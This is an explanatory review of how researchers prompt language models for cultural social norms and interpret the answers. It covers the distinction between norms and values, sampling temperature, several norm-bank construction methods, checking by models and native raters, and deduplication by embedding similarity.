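# Whose cultural norms do language models report? Eliciting social norms from AI models and interpreting the answers

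## What are social norms, and what is being asked when a language model is asked for them?

Social norms are the shared, mostly unwritten rules about what behaviour is acceptable in a given situation and group. They govern how strangers greet each other, who pays for dinner and when a guest ought to leave. Nobody designed them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar, which people also follow without having agreed on it. Anthropologists, sociologists and economists have long studied norms by observing and questioning people. Since about 2020, computer scientists have also been asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, a researcher might ask a model what people in Iran consider rude and treat the replies as data about Iran or about the model.

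Prompting a language model for a response about a norm is usually called elicitation, whether the response is a list, a rating, a choice or advice. How useful the response is depends on the kind of rule the prompt was about and on how the model produced it.

### Norms and values

A value is a broad belief about what is desirable, such as tradition, independence or respect for elders. It leaves open what anyone should do. A norm, such as "Do not call your father by his first name", picks out an action and implies a group of people who would object to it.

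One value can support many norms. CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese and American norms in *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*. They drew three norms about elders from a single answer on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The norms are that it is impolite to confront elders directly even when they are wrong, appropriate to argue with them in private, and shameful to point out their mistakes in front of a crowd. Someone who knew only that the writer valued respect for elders could hardly have guessed that arguing in private was acceptable.

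Inferring a value from a norm is no safer than inferring a norm from a value. In a study of 329 Japanese university students, Yokotani found that students who addressed their fathers with kinship terms saw them as more emotionally accessible and talked with them more than students who did not. He interpreted the use of kinship terms as a sign of respect. That may well be right in Japan, but it is not evidence about respect in a family elsewhere whose children use first names without offending anyone.

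Research on language models often blurs norms and values. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications, defines values as beliefs and desirable ends that people rank by importance, and norms as rules or principles that govern behaviour. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) quotes both definitions but says it largely ignores the difference. The wording of a study's questions is therefore a better guide than its title to whether it measured norms or values.

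### What people do, what they expect of each other, and what they privately think

Even a question about a single norm can have several correct answers, because a social norm depends on more than one belief. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two, and much of the field now uses her account. An *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. A *normative expectation* is the belief that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. According to Bicchieri, people prefer to conform provided they hold both beliefs, and their behaviour changes if the beliefs do.

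This condition distinguishes social norms from conventions and moral norms. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention, because the empirical expectation is enough to make people do it. A rule against harming people for no reason is a moral norm, because most people's commitment to it does not depend on what others do.

Psychologists similarly distinguish a *descriptive norm*, which is what people do, from an *injunctive norm*, which is what people think others approve or disapprove of. Both differ from a *personal normative belief*, which is what someone privately thinks is right. Bicchieri predicts that the normative expectation will guide behaviour when it conflicts with the private belief.

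People's own attitudes can differ from what they believe others' attitudes to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Bicchieri describes a more extreme case, in which most members of a group dislike a norm but all of them still obey it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each member sees the others comply, assumes they approve of the norm, and keeps quiet about disliking it.

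Suppose a researcher asks a model whether landlords in that town find unmarried tenants acceptable, and the model replies that opinion is divided. The reply misstates the landlords' private views but roughly matches what they believe about each other. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends on whether the human respondents were asked for their own views or for their beliefs about other people's. Models may also lean towards the public version of a norm, since people who hide their dislike of a rule presumably hide it in writing too.

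Changing one word in the question can change a model's answer. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-authored, asked 871 people and six models how observers would respond to 450 everyday norm violations, and then how they should respond. People expected gossip but did not endorse it, and they preferred restraint under both wordings. The models tended to answer with gossip for "would" and open verbal confrontation for "should". The six models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer versions have since replaced. "Should" is also ambiguous, because a respondent can take it as asking for their own opinion or for the community's, which Bicchieri's scheme distinguishes.

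The word "descriptive" is also ambiguous. In ethics, a descriptive study records people's moral judgments without endorsing them. Computer scientists often use the word in that sense when they call a statement such as "it is rude to interrupt" a descriptive norm. By the psychologists' definition, the statement is injunctive, because it expresses disapproval rather than describing how often people interrupt. CH-Wang and colleagues define descriptive norms as what people actually do, but then collect statements about what is appropriate, impolite or shameful. From here on, "descriptive" has the psychologists' meaning.

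### How a model produces an answer

A language model learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. This teaches it grammar, facts and which judgments tend to follow which actions. Developers then tune the model to favour the kinds of answers that human raters prefer when they compare several. Both stages shape what it says about norms. Liu, Samir and colleagues point out that the model receives its training text as one unattributed stream, so its answers come from no particular person. They call the result a "voice from nowhere". Tuning and other design choices then add the developers' preferences.

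To answer a prompt, the model gives every possible next word a probability, picks one by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the draw, which researchers call sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different occasions. A setting called *temperature* controls how much they differ. If *z* is the model's score for a word and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the word is

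p(word) = exp(*z*/*T*) / (the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all candidate words).

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, and raising it brings the words' probabilities closer together. For illustration, we can assume that only three words can follow the unfinished sentence "Calling your father by his first name is ...".

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
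| rude | 80% | 62% | 49% |
| disrespectful | 19% | 30% | 34% |
| fine | 1% | 8% | 17% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "rude" almost every time. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. With a total of 90% and a temperature of 1, "fine" could never appear in this example, however often the researcher asked.

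The 8% describes the model's next word, not the share of people who see nothing wrong with first names. It reflects both the training text and what the tuning rewarded. A hundred answers from one model are a hundred draws from one distribution, so they are not equivalent to a survey of a hundred people. When Rai and colleagues asked how strongly those involved in a violation would feel emotions such as guilt or anger, people's answers covered the whole scale fairly evenly, while those of all six models bunched together.

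### Three things that "the model reflects a culture" can mean

A claim that a model does or doesn't reflect Japanese culture can rest on different observations. The model may be able to *report* Japanese norms when a prompt asks for them. It may use them *by default* when the prompt names no country. Or it may *apply* them when it advises someone from Japan.

| Sense | Example of a prompt | What would count as evidence |
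|---|---|---|
| Report | "In Japan, is it acceptable for adults to call their father by his first name?" | The reply agrees with what people in Japan say |
| Default | "Is it acceptable for adults to call their father by his first name?" | The reply fits Japanese judgments better than those of other societies |
| Apply | A student in Osaka wants help with a speech for her father's sixtieth birthday | The draft addresses him in a way her family would find proper, though she never raised the matter |

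For people as well as models, success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others, so each needs its own test. An American scholar of Japan could report its norms very accurately, judge her own children by American ones, and still give a Japanese student advice that would embarrass him at home. Liu, Samir and colleagues used their results on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to ask separately which cultures it knows about and which it is aligned with. The first question concerns reporting and the second concerns defaults, which earlier work had mostly found to be Western. On application, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen warn that a model's replies to direct questions do not always match its behaviour in conversation.

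What we should want from a model also differs between these senses. An accurate report is good in nearly every case. It is much less clear that a model should have any one society's norms as its default, or that the student in Osaka wants a speech that follows convention. She may be asking for help because she wants to break with it.

### Why a country stands for a culture

All three tests need a group of people whose norms the researcher can look up, and that group is nearly always a country. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen found that most of the work they surveyed groups people by country or by standard language. Countries are a practical choice because large international surveys such as the World Values Survey publish their results by country, so the human data is already grouped that way. A country's name also fits into a prompt without explanation.

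Using countries to stand for cultures also makes recruiting easier. For their study of norms in film plots from China, India, Iran and the United States, Liu, Samir and colleagues let anyone speak for a culture who had lived in the country for at least five of the past fifteen years. That is easier to check than whether someone is culturally Iranian. In studies of this kind, "Iranian norms" strictly means the norms put forward by a certain set of people with ties to Iran, and the label hides any differences among Iranians.

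### The rule of thumb

Researchers also needed a standard way to write norms down. Most use the *rule of thumb*, which *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A rule of thumb is a one-sentence norm that joins a judgment to an action, usually in the form "it is [judgment] to [action]". The paper's main example is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

Social Chemistry 101 began with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Another 30,000 were sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers read a situation and wrote one to five rules it brought to mind, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Their 292,000 rules form a norm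 bank, which is a large collection of norm statements.

Workers had to write rules at a middle level of generality. If the situation was that someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, and a rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific. The recommended answer was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them. Some labels separate social norms from morality, practical advice and plain statements of how things are, since a bare sentence can express any of the four. Another records what portion of people would probably agree with the rule, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation.

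The sentence form has no place for the group that holds the norm. "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", for example, does not specify who finds it rude. In Social Chemistry 101, that group is the workers who wrote and labelled the rules, and Forbes and colleagues state that their study covers English-speaking cultures in North America. CH-Wang and colleagues report that 94% of these workers had spent ten or more years in the United States, and for that reason used the collection as the American side of their comparison with China.

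The collection was built to train much smaller models to write such rules, but researchers still use it for other purposes. Liu, Samir and colleagues had their annotators choose from its list of 625 judgment words, whatever the country, and Rai and colleagues drew their 450 violations from the collection in 2026. Studies that borrow only the sentence form can fill it with norms from anywhere, but those that also borrow the situations start from the quarrels and embarrassments that English-speaking Reddit users and Dear Abby's readers thought worth writing about.

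## How do researchers get a model to describe a culture's norms?

Researchers can have a model write the norms itself, without starting from Reddit disputes. The most direct prompt would be "List the social norms of Iran", which leaves the subjects, settings and people up to the model. Most researchers fix some of these in advance. The prompts below paraphrase the main designs from 2022 to 2026, with a closed question at the end for comparison.

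| Starting point | Prompt, in paraphrase | Fixed by the researcher | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | "Here are five lines from a show about a Taiwanese family in America. Which social norms do they involve?" | The dialogue | Which norms are at stake |
| A social situation | "At a restaurant in India, an employee criticises his boss over office affairs. Which norms apply?" | Culture, place, topic, speakers, sentence form | The action and the judgment |
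| A concept or a culture | "Write statements about chopsticks that contrast cultures", or "Write statements that contrast Japan with other cultures" | One half of the pair | The other half, and the statement |
| A chain of actions | "Give as many if-then statements as you can about breakfast in Indonesia" | Country, subtopic, types of link | The actions and their order |
| A draft for editing | "Write 20 Iranian norms, each with a setting, a context and a label" | Settings, final wording, final labels | The first draft |
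| A user's request | "Someone in this country wants advice on sunscreen. Which norms bear on the reply?" | The request and the country | Which norms are relevant |
| A closed question | "In Iran, is this behaviour at a wedding expected, normal or taboo?" | Behaviour, setting, possible answers | One label |

An open prompt can bring up norms that no researcher had thought of. But there is no set of correct answers to check the responses against, and an omission is hard to interpret because the model may not have learned the norm, or the norm may just not have appeared in the few responses sampled. A closed question makes the model judge a specific behaviour, so researchers can compare its judgement with people's. But it covers only the behaviours and degrees of approval that someone thought to include.

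### Conversations and social situations

In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to infer norms from conversations. Their material included American and British television series (some about immigrant families), negotiations between the US and China, and Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. They split the transcripts into five-line pieces. Each prompt described the material, gave the dialogue and asked for norms. Some prompts also included a summary of the show or a sentence pattern to follow. This produced more than 20,500 distinct norms, 1,250 of them specific to a culture.

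In this design, the dialogue determines the subject, but the norm itself may come from the dialogue or from GPT-3's training data. Given dialogue from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family, GPT-3 produced the norm that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day. Sitcoms exaggerate for laughs, but the same claim may well have appeared in the training data, and the output doesn't show which source the norm came from.

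Transcripts are also hard to get for many cultures, so *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses invented situations instead. Each situation combines ten social factors. Five describe the conversation: its culture, place, topic and formality, and whether it involves a greeting, request, apology, persuasion or criticism. The other five describe the two speakers: their ages, their genders, their relation, how close they are and which of them has more power.

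Many combinations of these factors are absurd, such as a student and a professor chatting about trivial matters in a police station. To remove them, Pham and colleagues trained a small language model on about 41,000 situations that people or ChatGPT had labelled as plausible or implausible. They kept only situations that the small model rated at least 99.5% likely to be plausible. They also applied 30 handwritten rules. They then asked ChatGPT for norms for each remaining situation in turn, supplying patterns based on the rule of thumb, such as "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y], under situation [Z]".

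Pham and colleagues removed near-repeats and norms that failed a check, which left 155,929 norms from 28,804 situations. The norms cover six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan. The situations are spread fairly evenly, with about 4,500 to 5,100 for each culture. All six cultures share one list of topics, which runs from school life and cooking to farming and counter-terrorism. The list leaves out occasions that matter in only one of the cultures, such as a religious festival. ChatGPT also did not use many of the factors it was given. Pham and colleagues report that the norms were often too general for the situations that had prompted them, so the situations did not yield norms for as many different circumstances.

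### Concepts, cultures and chains of actions

Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, specified much less in advance. They wanted statements about as many cultures and everyday concepts as possible. Covering every pair from their starting lists of 19,940 concepts and 286 cultures would have taken 5.7 million prompts, many of them pointless, so their method, MANGO, names either a concept or a culture and has GPT-3.5 supply the other.

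Prompts about concepts produced 10,510 new cultures. Prompts about the old and new cultures then produced 11,256 new concepts, which Nguyen and colleagues used in more prompts about concepts. Every prompt also ran several times at a high temperature, so many statements had nearly the same meaning. The researchers merged these, leaving 167,396 statements. The process cost $112 and took less than five hours.

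Every MANGO prompt included five examples of contrasts between cultures, such as rice being a staple in East Asia but a side dish in Europe. GPT-3.5 produced similar contrasts. For Japan, it generated the statement that tipping is uncommon there but expected in the United States. Prompting for contrasts discourages statements that are true everywhere, but it is also likely to produce claims of difference between societies that hardly differ. The United States also seems to have been the second culture in these contrasts very often. It has 9,097 statements in the final collection, about twice as many as Japan, the next country.

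Some of MANGO's starting concepts and all of its starting cultures came from CANDLE, a collection of sentences extracted from web pages (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023, *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*). Crowd workers rated how plausible the statements were as cultural knowledge on a scale from 0 to 2, giving MANGO an average of 1.53 and CANDLE 1.42. Because a model generated MANGO's sentences, a reader who doubts one can't look up a source page to see who wrote it and why, as they can with a sentence from CANDLE.

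Many of MANGO's statements are not social norms. For example, the statement that chopsticks are the standard utensils in Japan describes what people do. The statement about tipping in Japan combines a descriptive norm (tipping is uncommon) with an injunctive one (people may find it rude). Anyone who uses the collection as a norm bank has to separate the descriptive content from the injunctive.

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, objected that such collections reduce customs to isolated facts. An Indonesian wedding, for example, involves a series of steps from the proposal onwards, and their order matters. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for pairs of linked actions in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on 65 subtopics such as greetings, wedding gifts and inheritance. A link could express what someone needs to do beforehand, what they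 or others will probably want to do next, or how the action affects them or others. With a second prompt, the researchers asked for the steps between a link's two actions and for what would follow. Three rounds of this produced 37,363 links in English, which they call a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph.

Two native speakers per country judged a sample. They found 96.6% of the English links about England correct, but only 40.0% specific to England. A link such as "if someone gives a gift, they get thanked" would be correct in most places. Correct links did not always form a sensible chain. For Japan, the raters accepted 88.3% of the links but only 42.9% of the chains.

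If-then links are also limited as a source of norms because they predict what people will do but don't show whether anyone would mind if they did something else. In Bicchieri's terms, the prompt elicits empirical expectations but not normative ones.

### Models that check their own norms

The norms in NormSAGE and Multi-Cultural Norm Base passed through a check by the same model that had written them. Fung and colleagues gave GPT-3 a norm, asked "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?", and told it to answer yes or no and explain why. From the probabilities of the two words, they calculated how strongly it favoured "yes":

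score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

They discarded norms that scored below 0.7. They then checked whether the conversation followed the norm, broke it or had nothing to do with it, and removed norms that were probably irrelevant. Pham and colleagues asked ChatGPT a similar yes/no question and required a probability of 0.85 for "yes". This is a next-word probability, so it doesn't measure the share of people who would agree with the norm or the chance that the norm is right.

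One objection is that the procedure is circular, because a model that has learned something false about Afghan greetings can write a false norm and then rate it correct. Fung and colleagues tested their check on 100 norms, half of which crowd workers had judged incorrect. GPT-3 classified 81% of them correctly, and T0pp, a much smaller model that had not written the norms, classified 82% correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect norm, however, T0pp would score the correct one higher 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-3. Fung and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 tended to treat its own content and phrasing as signs of correctness. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect if circularity is a real problem. Using a different model as the checker only partly solves the problem, since both models will have learned from similar text.

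Self-checking removes a lot of bad output. When crowd workers compared norms from different methods for the same dialogue, they rated GPT-3's unchecked norms among the best in 25.5% of cases and its checked norms among the best in 51.3%. Some of the improvement must come from the relevance check, which requires no cultural knowledge beyond understanding the conversation.

Researchers usually respond to the objection that this method is circular by having people from the culture rate a sample of the norms. Pham and colleagues used a test in the local language to recruit native crowd workers, who rated 200 norms per culture from 1 to 5. They rated correctness, which is how true the norm is of the culture, and well-formedness, which is whether the sentence is self-contained and includes both an action and a judgment.

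| Culture | Correctness | Well-formedness |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Chinese | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Afghan | 4.02 | 3.97 |
| American | 4.01 | 3.73 |
| Indian | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| British | 3.16 | 3.29 |

The British norms may have scored much lower than the Afghan ones because the British raters were stricter. That is likelier than ChatGPT knowing Afghan norms much better than British ones, which would be surprising for a model that learned mostly from English text. The British raters also gave low marks for well-formedness, although the same model had written all the norms to the same patterns. Different people rated each culture's norms, so the data don't show how British raters would have scored the Afghan norms, or how Afghan raters would have scored the British ones.

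The British norms may also actually have been worse. The procedure kept 6.7 norms per situation for Britain and 3.6 for Afghanistan, so ChatGPT may have approved British norms too readily. It is also unclear how many people produced each score. The paper's limitations section mentions one annotator per culture, but its appendix mentions five native raters per norm, so the British score may reflect only one person's opinion.

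Researchers could make such scores comparable by having every group rate some of the same norms. Fung and colleagues instead took pairs of contradictory norms from two cultures, hid the names of the cultures, and asked people familiar with both to decide which norm belonged to which. The raters were right 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same people judged both cultures, so their strictness did not matter. But a familiar stereotype is also easy to match to a culture, so this test shows that the norms are recognisable, not that they are true.

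The raters also have to know the culture for their ratings to answer the objection. In MANGO's evaluation, 20.8% of annotators said they were unfamiliar with the cultures and were instructed to search the internet. Even the best raters see only the norms they are given, so they can't notice when a model has rejected a true norm because the custom was missing from its training data.

### Drafts that native speakers edit

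In *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) used a model only for the first draft of their collection of Iranian norms. Two native Farsi speakers compared 100 sample norms from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and chose Claude because its norms were the most specific to Iran. Their prompt asked for norms in Farsi and listed possible settings, such as a mosque, the metro, a traditional bazaar and the Persian New Year. To get more varied norms, they also asked for behaviour that is expected even though it may not be good, norms that would surprise foreigners, and norms that change with the setting.

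Three native speakers then corrected Claude's 2,100 draft norms and removed those that were irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical, leaving 1,500. They added about 200 more, mostly where the rule differed between groups. For example, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for men and taboo for women. They discarded Claude's labels, which they had requested only to make its norms more decisive. Instead, each of the three labelled every norm as expected, normal or taboo, and the majority vote determined the final label.

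This procedure avoids circularity for the norms in the collection, because people, not the model, decided whether each one was right. It does much less about missing norms, because an editor can strike out a false norm when she sees it but has to think of a missing one herself. The collection is also not a representative sample of everyday life in Iran, because the request was for norms that surprise foreigners. Saffari and colleagues acknowledge that human experts might have picked different norms, and they plan to look for ways of collecting norms without language models. Their three annotators, two men and a woman, were also a narrow group, since all were Muslim university students living abroad.

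Saffari and colleagues then used the finished collection as a closed test, in which they gave six models a norm with its setting and asked for one of the three labels. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. A perfect score is 1. With an English prompt that named Iran, GPT-4o scored 0.81 on "taboo", 0.79 on "expected" and only 0.19 on "normal".

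The annotators themselves agreed least about "normal", so we can't yet conclude that GPT-4o knew what Iranians require and forbid but not what they tolerate. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.38 for "normal" and 0.76 for "taboo". The definitions in the prompt may have added to the confusion, because they mix how common a behaviour is with how people feel about it. "Expected" meant widely accepted, "normal" meant tolerated but not necessarily common or preferred, and "taboo" meant uncommon, so no label fits something that most people do and most people disapprove of.

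Layout also mattered. When Saffari and colleagues put the same information in a running sentence instead of separate fields, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Closed questions are easier to score than open ones, but the answers still depend on how the researcher asks the question.

Some of the errors were clearly about Iran. GPT-4o labelled a woman travelling abroad without her husband's permission as "expected", but the annotators had labelled it taboo. GPT-4o averaged 0.55 on norms that the annotators considered specific to Iran and 0.61 on the rest.

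### Norms for a particular request

A list of a country's norms is of little use to someone who is talking to a chatbot about something else. In one of MANGO's tests, GPT-3.5 had to write the next line for Kenji, who is at a restaurant in Tokyo with an American friend who wants to leave 10,000 yen for an 8,000 yen bill. GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank him for the generous tip. When Nguyen and colleagues added MANGO's statement about tipping in Japan to the prompt, Kenji politely explained that tips were unnecessary. GPT-3.5 had generated that statement itself earlier, so it could already state the norm but didn't apply it until the statement was in the prompt. But adding norms to the prompt works only if the collection contains the right norm and the search finds it.

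In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write the relevant norms when a request comes in. They took 610 norms, spanning 124 countries and regions, from existing collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into short scenarios in which someone follows the norm, someone breaks it, or nobody has acted yet. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to read a scenario and state the norm behind it. Including violations matters because a model could otherwise learn to present whatever people do in a scenario as the norm.

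When a user asks something, this norm generator writes up to about three statements about what people in that setting would expect. A second model, with no extra training, receives the request and these statements and writes the reply. In the paper's example, the second model adds advice on what to wear to a reply about sunscreen.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that supplies reference norms for each question. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the replies, and another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether they matched the reference norms.

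| Source of the norms | Replies with at least one matching norm | Average share of a reply's claims that match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without extra training | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| The same, with three examples in the prompt | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained by NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without extra training | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from writing down the relevant norms before replying. Training adds about four percentage points in that column and more in the second. These gains are uncertain, because when two people scored the replies to 50 of the questions, they found matching norms in 73% of NORMCRAFT's replies and 75% of those from the untrained generator with three examples, a difference well within the margin of error.

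The evidence supports the separate step more strongly than the training. When Zhang and colleagues added NORMCRAFT's norms to the prompt, the share of replies with a matching norm rose by 13.5 to 36.4 percentage points across all fourteen models they tried, and the smallest models tended to gain the most. A model that already does well may not benefit. On multiple-choice questions about social knowledge, the largest model's score fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

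### Generated norms as training data

Researchers also use norm collections to train smaller models. Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on their 155,929 norms and on negated versions of some of them, to teach it to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. After training, the model's F1 score on EtiCor, a collection of etiquette statements from five world regions, rose from 72.5 to 81.0 out of 100.

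The regional scores cast doubt on whether the model had learned much about particular cultures. Its score on Latin American etiquette rose from 67.7 to 76.1, almost exactly the average gain, although the training data contains no Latin American norms. Llama 3 may have learned what polite behaviour generally sounds like, or just how to do this kind of task. Adding the most relevant norm to the untrained model's prompt gave it the information without the practice, and raised the overall score by only 2.9 points.

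Fung and colleagues got a similar result when they trained GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, on NormSAGE's output. It learned the form of a norm better than the content. Raters gave its norms 4.2 out of 5 for well-formedness, close to the 4.5 for the best version of NormSAGE, but only 3.7 for correctness, compared with 4.6.

Adding generated statements to the prompt, without training the model, has had mixed results. Tonga and colleagues gave a dozen small models statements or chains from their graph before multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point on the Indonesian questions. On the Arab questions, it fell by as much as 1.5 points or rose by as much as 0.4, depending on the format and language of the additions. Individual models differed widely. With statements in Arabic, one version of Qwen2.5 rose from 49.3%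 to 59.6%, while one version of Llama 3.1 fell from 49.3% to 37.2%.

A higher benchmark score shows that the model agrees more often with the benchmark's answers. If the generated norms and the benchmark share a mistake, learning that mistake raises the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that reference norms can omit equally valid practices, so a good reply can lose marks. They add that one family of models both wrote and reviewed their training scenarios, so its assumptions and blind spots may have survived the review. Their norm generator did improve most on test scenarios that they had built in the same way as the training data. Its score for matching the reference norms (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.17 over the untrained version on those scenarios, compared with 0.11 on SafeWorld.

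## Why do the descriptions repeat, and how are repeats counted and removed?

When researchers generate hundreds of thousands of norms, they get many of them more than once. Some repeats are rewordings within one culture. For tipping in Japan, MANGO's prompts produced both "Not a common practice" and "Not a common practice and may even be seen as rude". A model may also give the same norm, such as greeting elders first, for Japan, Peru and Kenya. And different models may give the same answer to the same prompt.

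Builders of norm banks routinely remove rewordings, which are the easiest repeats to find. This doesn't remove repeats across countries and across models, which matter more when the output is used as evidence about cultures.

### How a program recognises a rewording

"Refuse a gift once before accepting it" and "Decline a present the first time someone offers it" have few words in common, so a program that compared spelling would miss the repeat. Researchers use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

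similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, the arrows for (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

Two sentences can get a high similarity score just because they are about the same thing. "It is polite to tip in Japan" and "It is rude to tip in Japan" contradict each other, but they differ by one word and their embeddings will usually be close. A program that removes near-identical sentences can therefore remove one side of a disagreement.

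### Deleting pairs and building clusters

The simplest procedure is to compare every pair of norms and delete one from each pair whose similarity is above a threshold. Pham and colleagues did this for Multi-Cultural Norm Base with embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and a threshold of 0.95. They treated each culture separately, so the program never compared a British norm with a Canadian one. The result can depend on the order of deletion. If norm A is close to B and B is close to C, but A is not close to C, deleting B leaves two norms, while deleting A and C leaves one.

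Comparing every pair takes much more computation as a collection grows. For MANGO, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate 581,563 distinct assertions. Simple filters removed those that were too long or too short, had more than one sentence, or named a vague group such as "Other cultures". That left 507,780 assertions, or about 129 billion pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided the work by sorting the concepts into 4,571 groups and the cultures into 1,610. This put "tipping" with "leaving tip" and "Japan" with "Japanese culture". Within each combination of a concept group and a culture group, an algorithm started with each assertion in its own cluster and kept merging the two closest clusters until the remaining ones were too far apart. GPT-3.5 then wrote one sentence to represent each cluster. This produced 167,396 clusters with about three assertions each on average, and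 the largest had 141.

The algorithm stopped merging at a distance of 1.5, which is looser than it may sound. For embeddings scaled to length 1,

distance² = 2 − 2 × similarity,

so a distance of 1.5 corresponds to a similarity of about −0.13. Under the merging rule in MANGO, called Ward's linkage, distances grow with the size of the clusters, so the limit does keep large clusters apart. But two single assertions in the same concept and culture groups would nearly always merge, even if they made different points. Meanwhile, two rewordings whose concepts had landed in different groups could never merge.

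Tonga and colleagues also used embeddings to remove duplicates from their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. They counted duplicates together with malformed statements, and kept 37,363 of 38,858 English statements and 16,709 of 17,043 statements in other languages.

| Collection | Procedure | Statements compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANGO | Merge into clusters, up to a distance of 1.5 | Those on similar concepts and cultures | 507,780 assertions became 167,396 clusters |
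| Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (English) | Remove duplicates and malformed statements | Those in the same language | 37,363 of 38,858 remained |
| Multi-Cultural Norm Base | Delete one of each pair above 0.95 | Those on the same culture | 155,929 remained, after ChatGPT's check as well |

MANGO shrank by 67% and the English graph by 4%, but this does not mean that GPT-3.5 repeated itself far more than GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues ran every MANGO prompt five times, which was bound to produce repeats. Tonga and colleagues removed many potential repeats from the English graph before they started counting. When a new action had a similarity above 0.8 to one already in the graph, their program reused the existing action.

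The thresholds are not comparable either. Lowering the similarity threshold increases the number of repeats counted in the same data, and a score of 0.95 from one embedding model is not equivalent to 0.95 from another. BERT, for instance, tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated sentences. To compare how much two models repeat themselves, a researcher would need to give both the same prompts the same number of times and apply one procedure to both sets of answers. People would also have to check some pairs just above and below the threshold.

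### Counting repeats across countries

The count also depends on whether the program compares norms from different countries. In this toy example, a model gives five norms for each of three invented countries, and three of the five are the same for all three countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given for all three | Thank your host | Thank your host | Thank your host |
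| | Knock before entering | Knock before entering | Knock before entering |
| | Don't interrupt | Don't interrupt | Don't interrupt |
| Given for one | Take off your shoes indoors | Tip the waiter | Pour other people's drinks first |
| | Bring fruit when you visit | Kiss friends on the cheek | Refuse a gift once |

Deduplication within countries removes nothing, so all 15 statements remain. Deduplication across countries leaves 9, which are the three shared norms and the six others.

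Counting all 15 statements makes the collection look more varied than it is, because nine of them express only three norms. The count of 9 distinct norms does not show how many countries the model applied each one to. If the program keeps only the first copy it finds, Country A has five norms while B and C have two each, and thanking one's host looks like a custom of Country A only. It would be better to keep each norm once, with a list of the countries for which the model gave it. Both counts could then be calculated from the same file.

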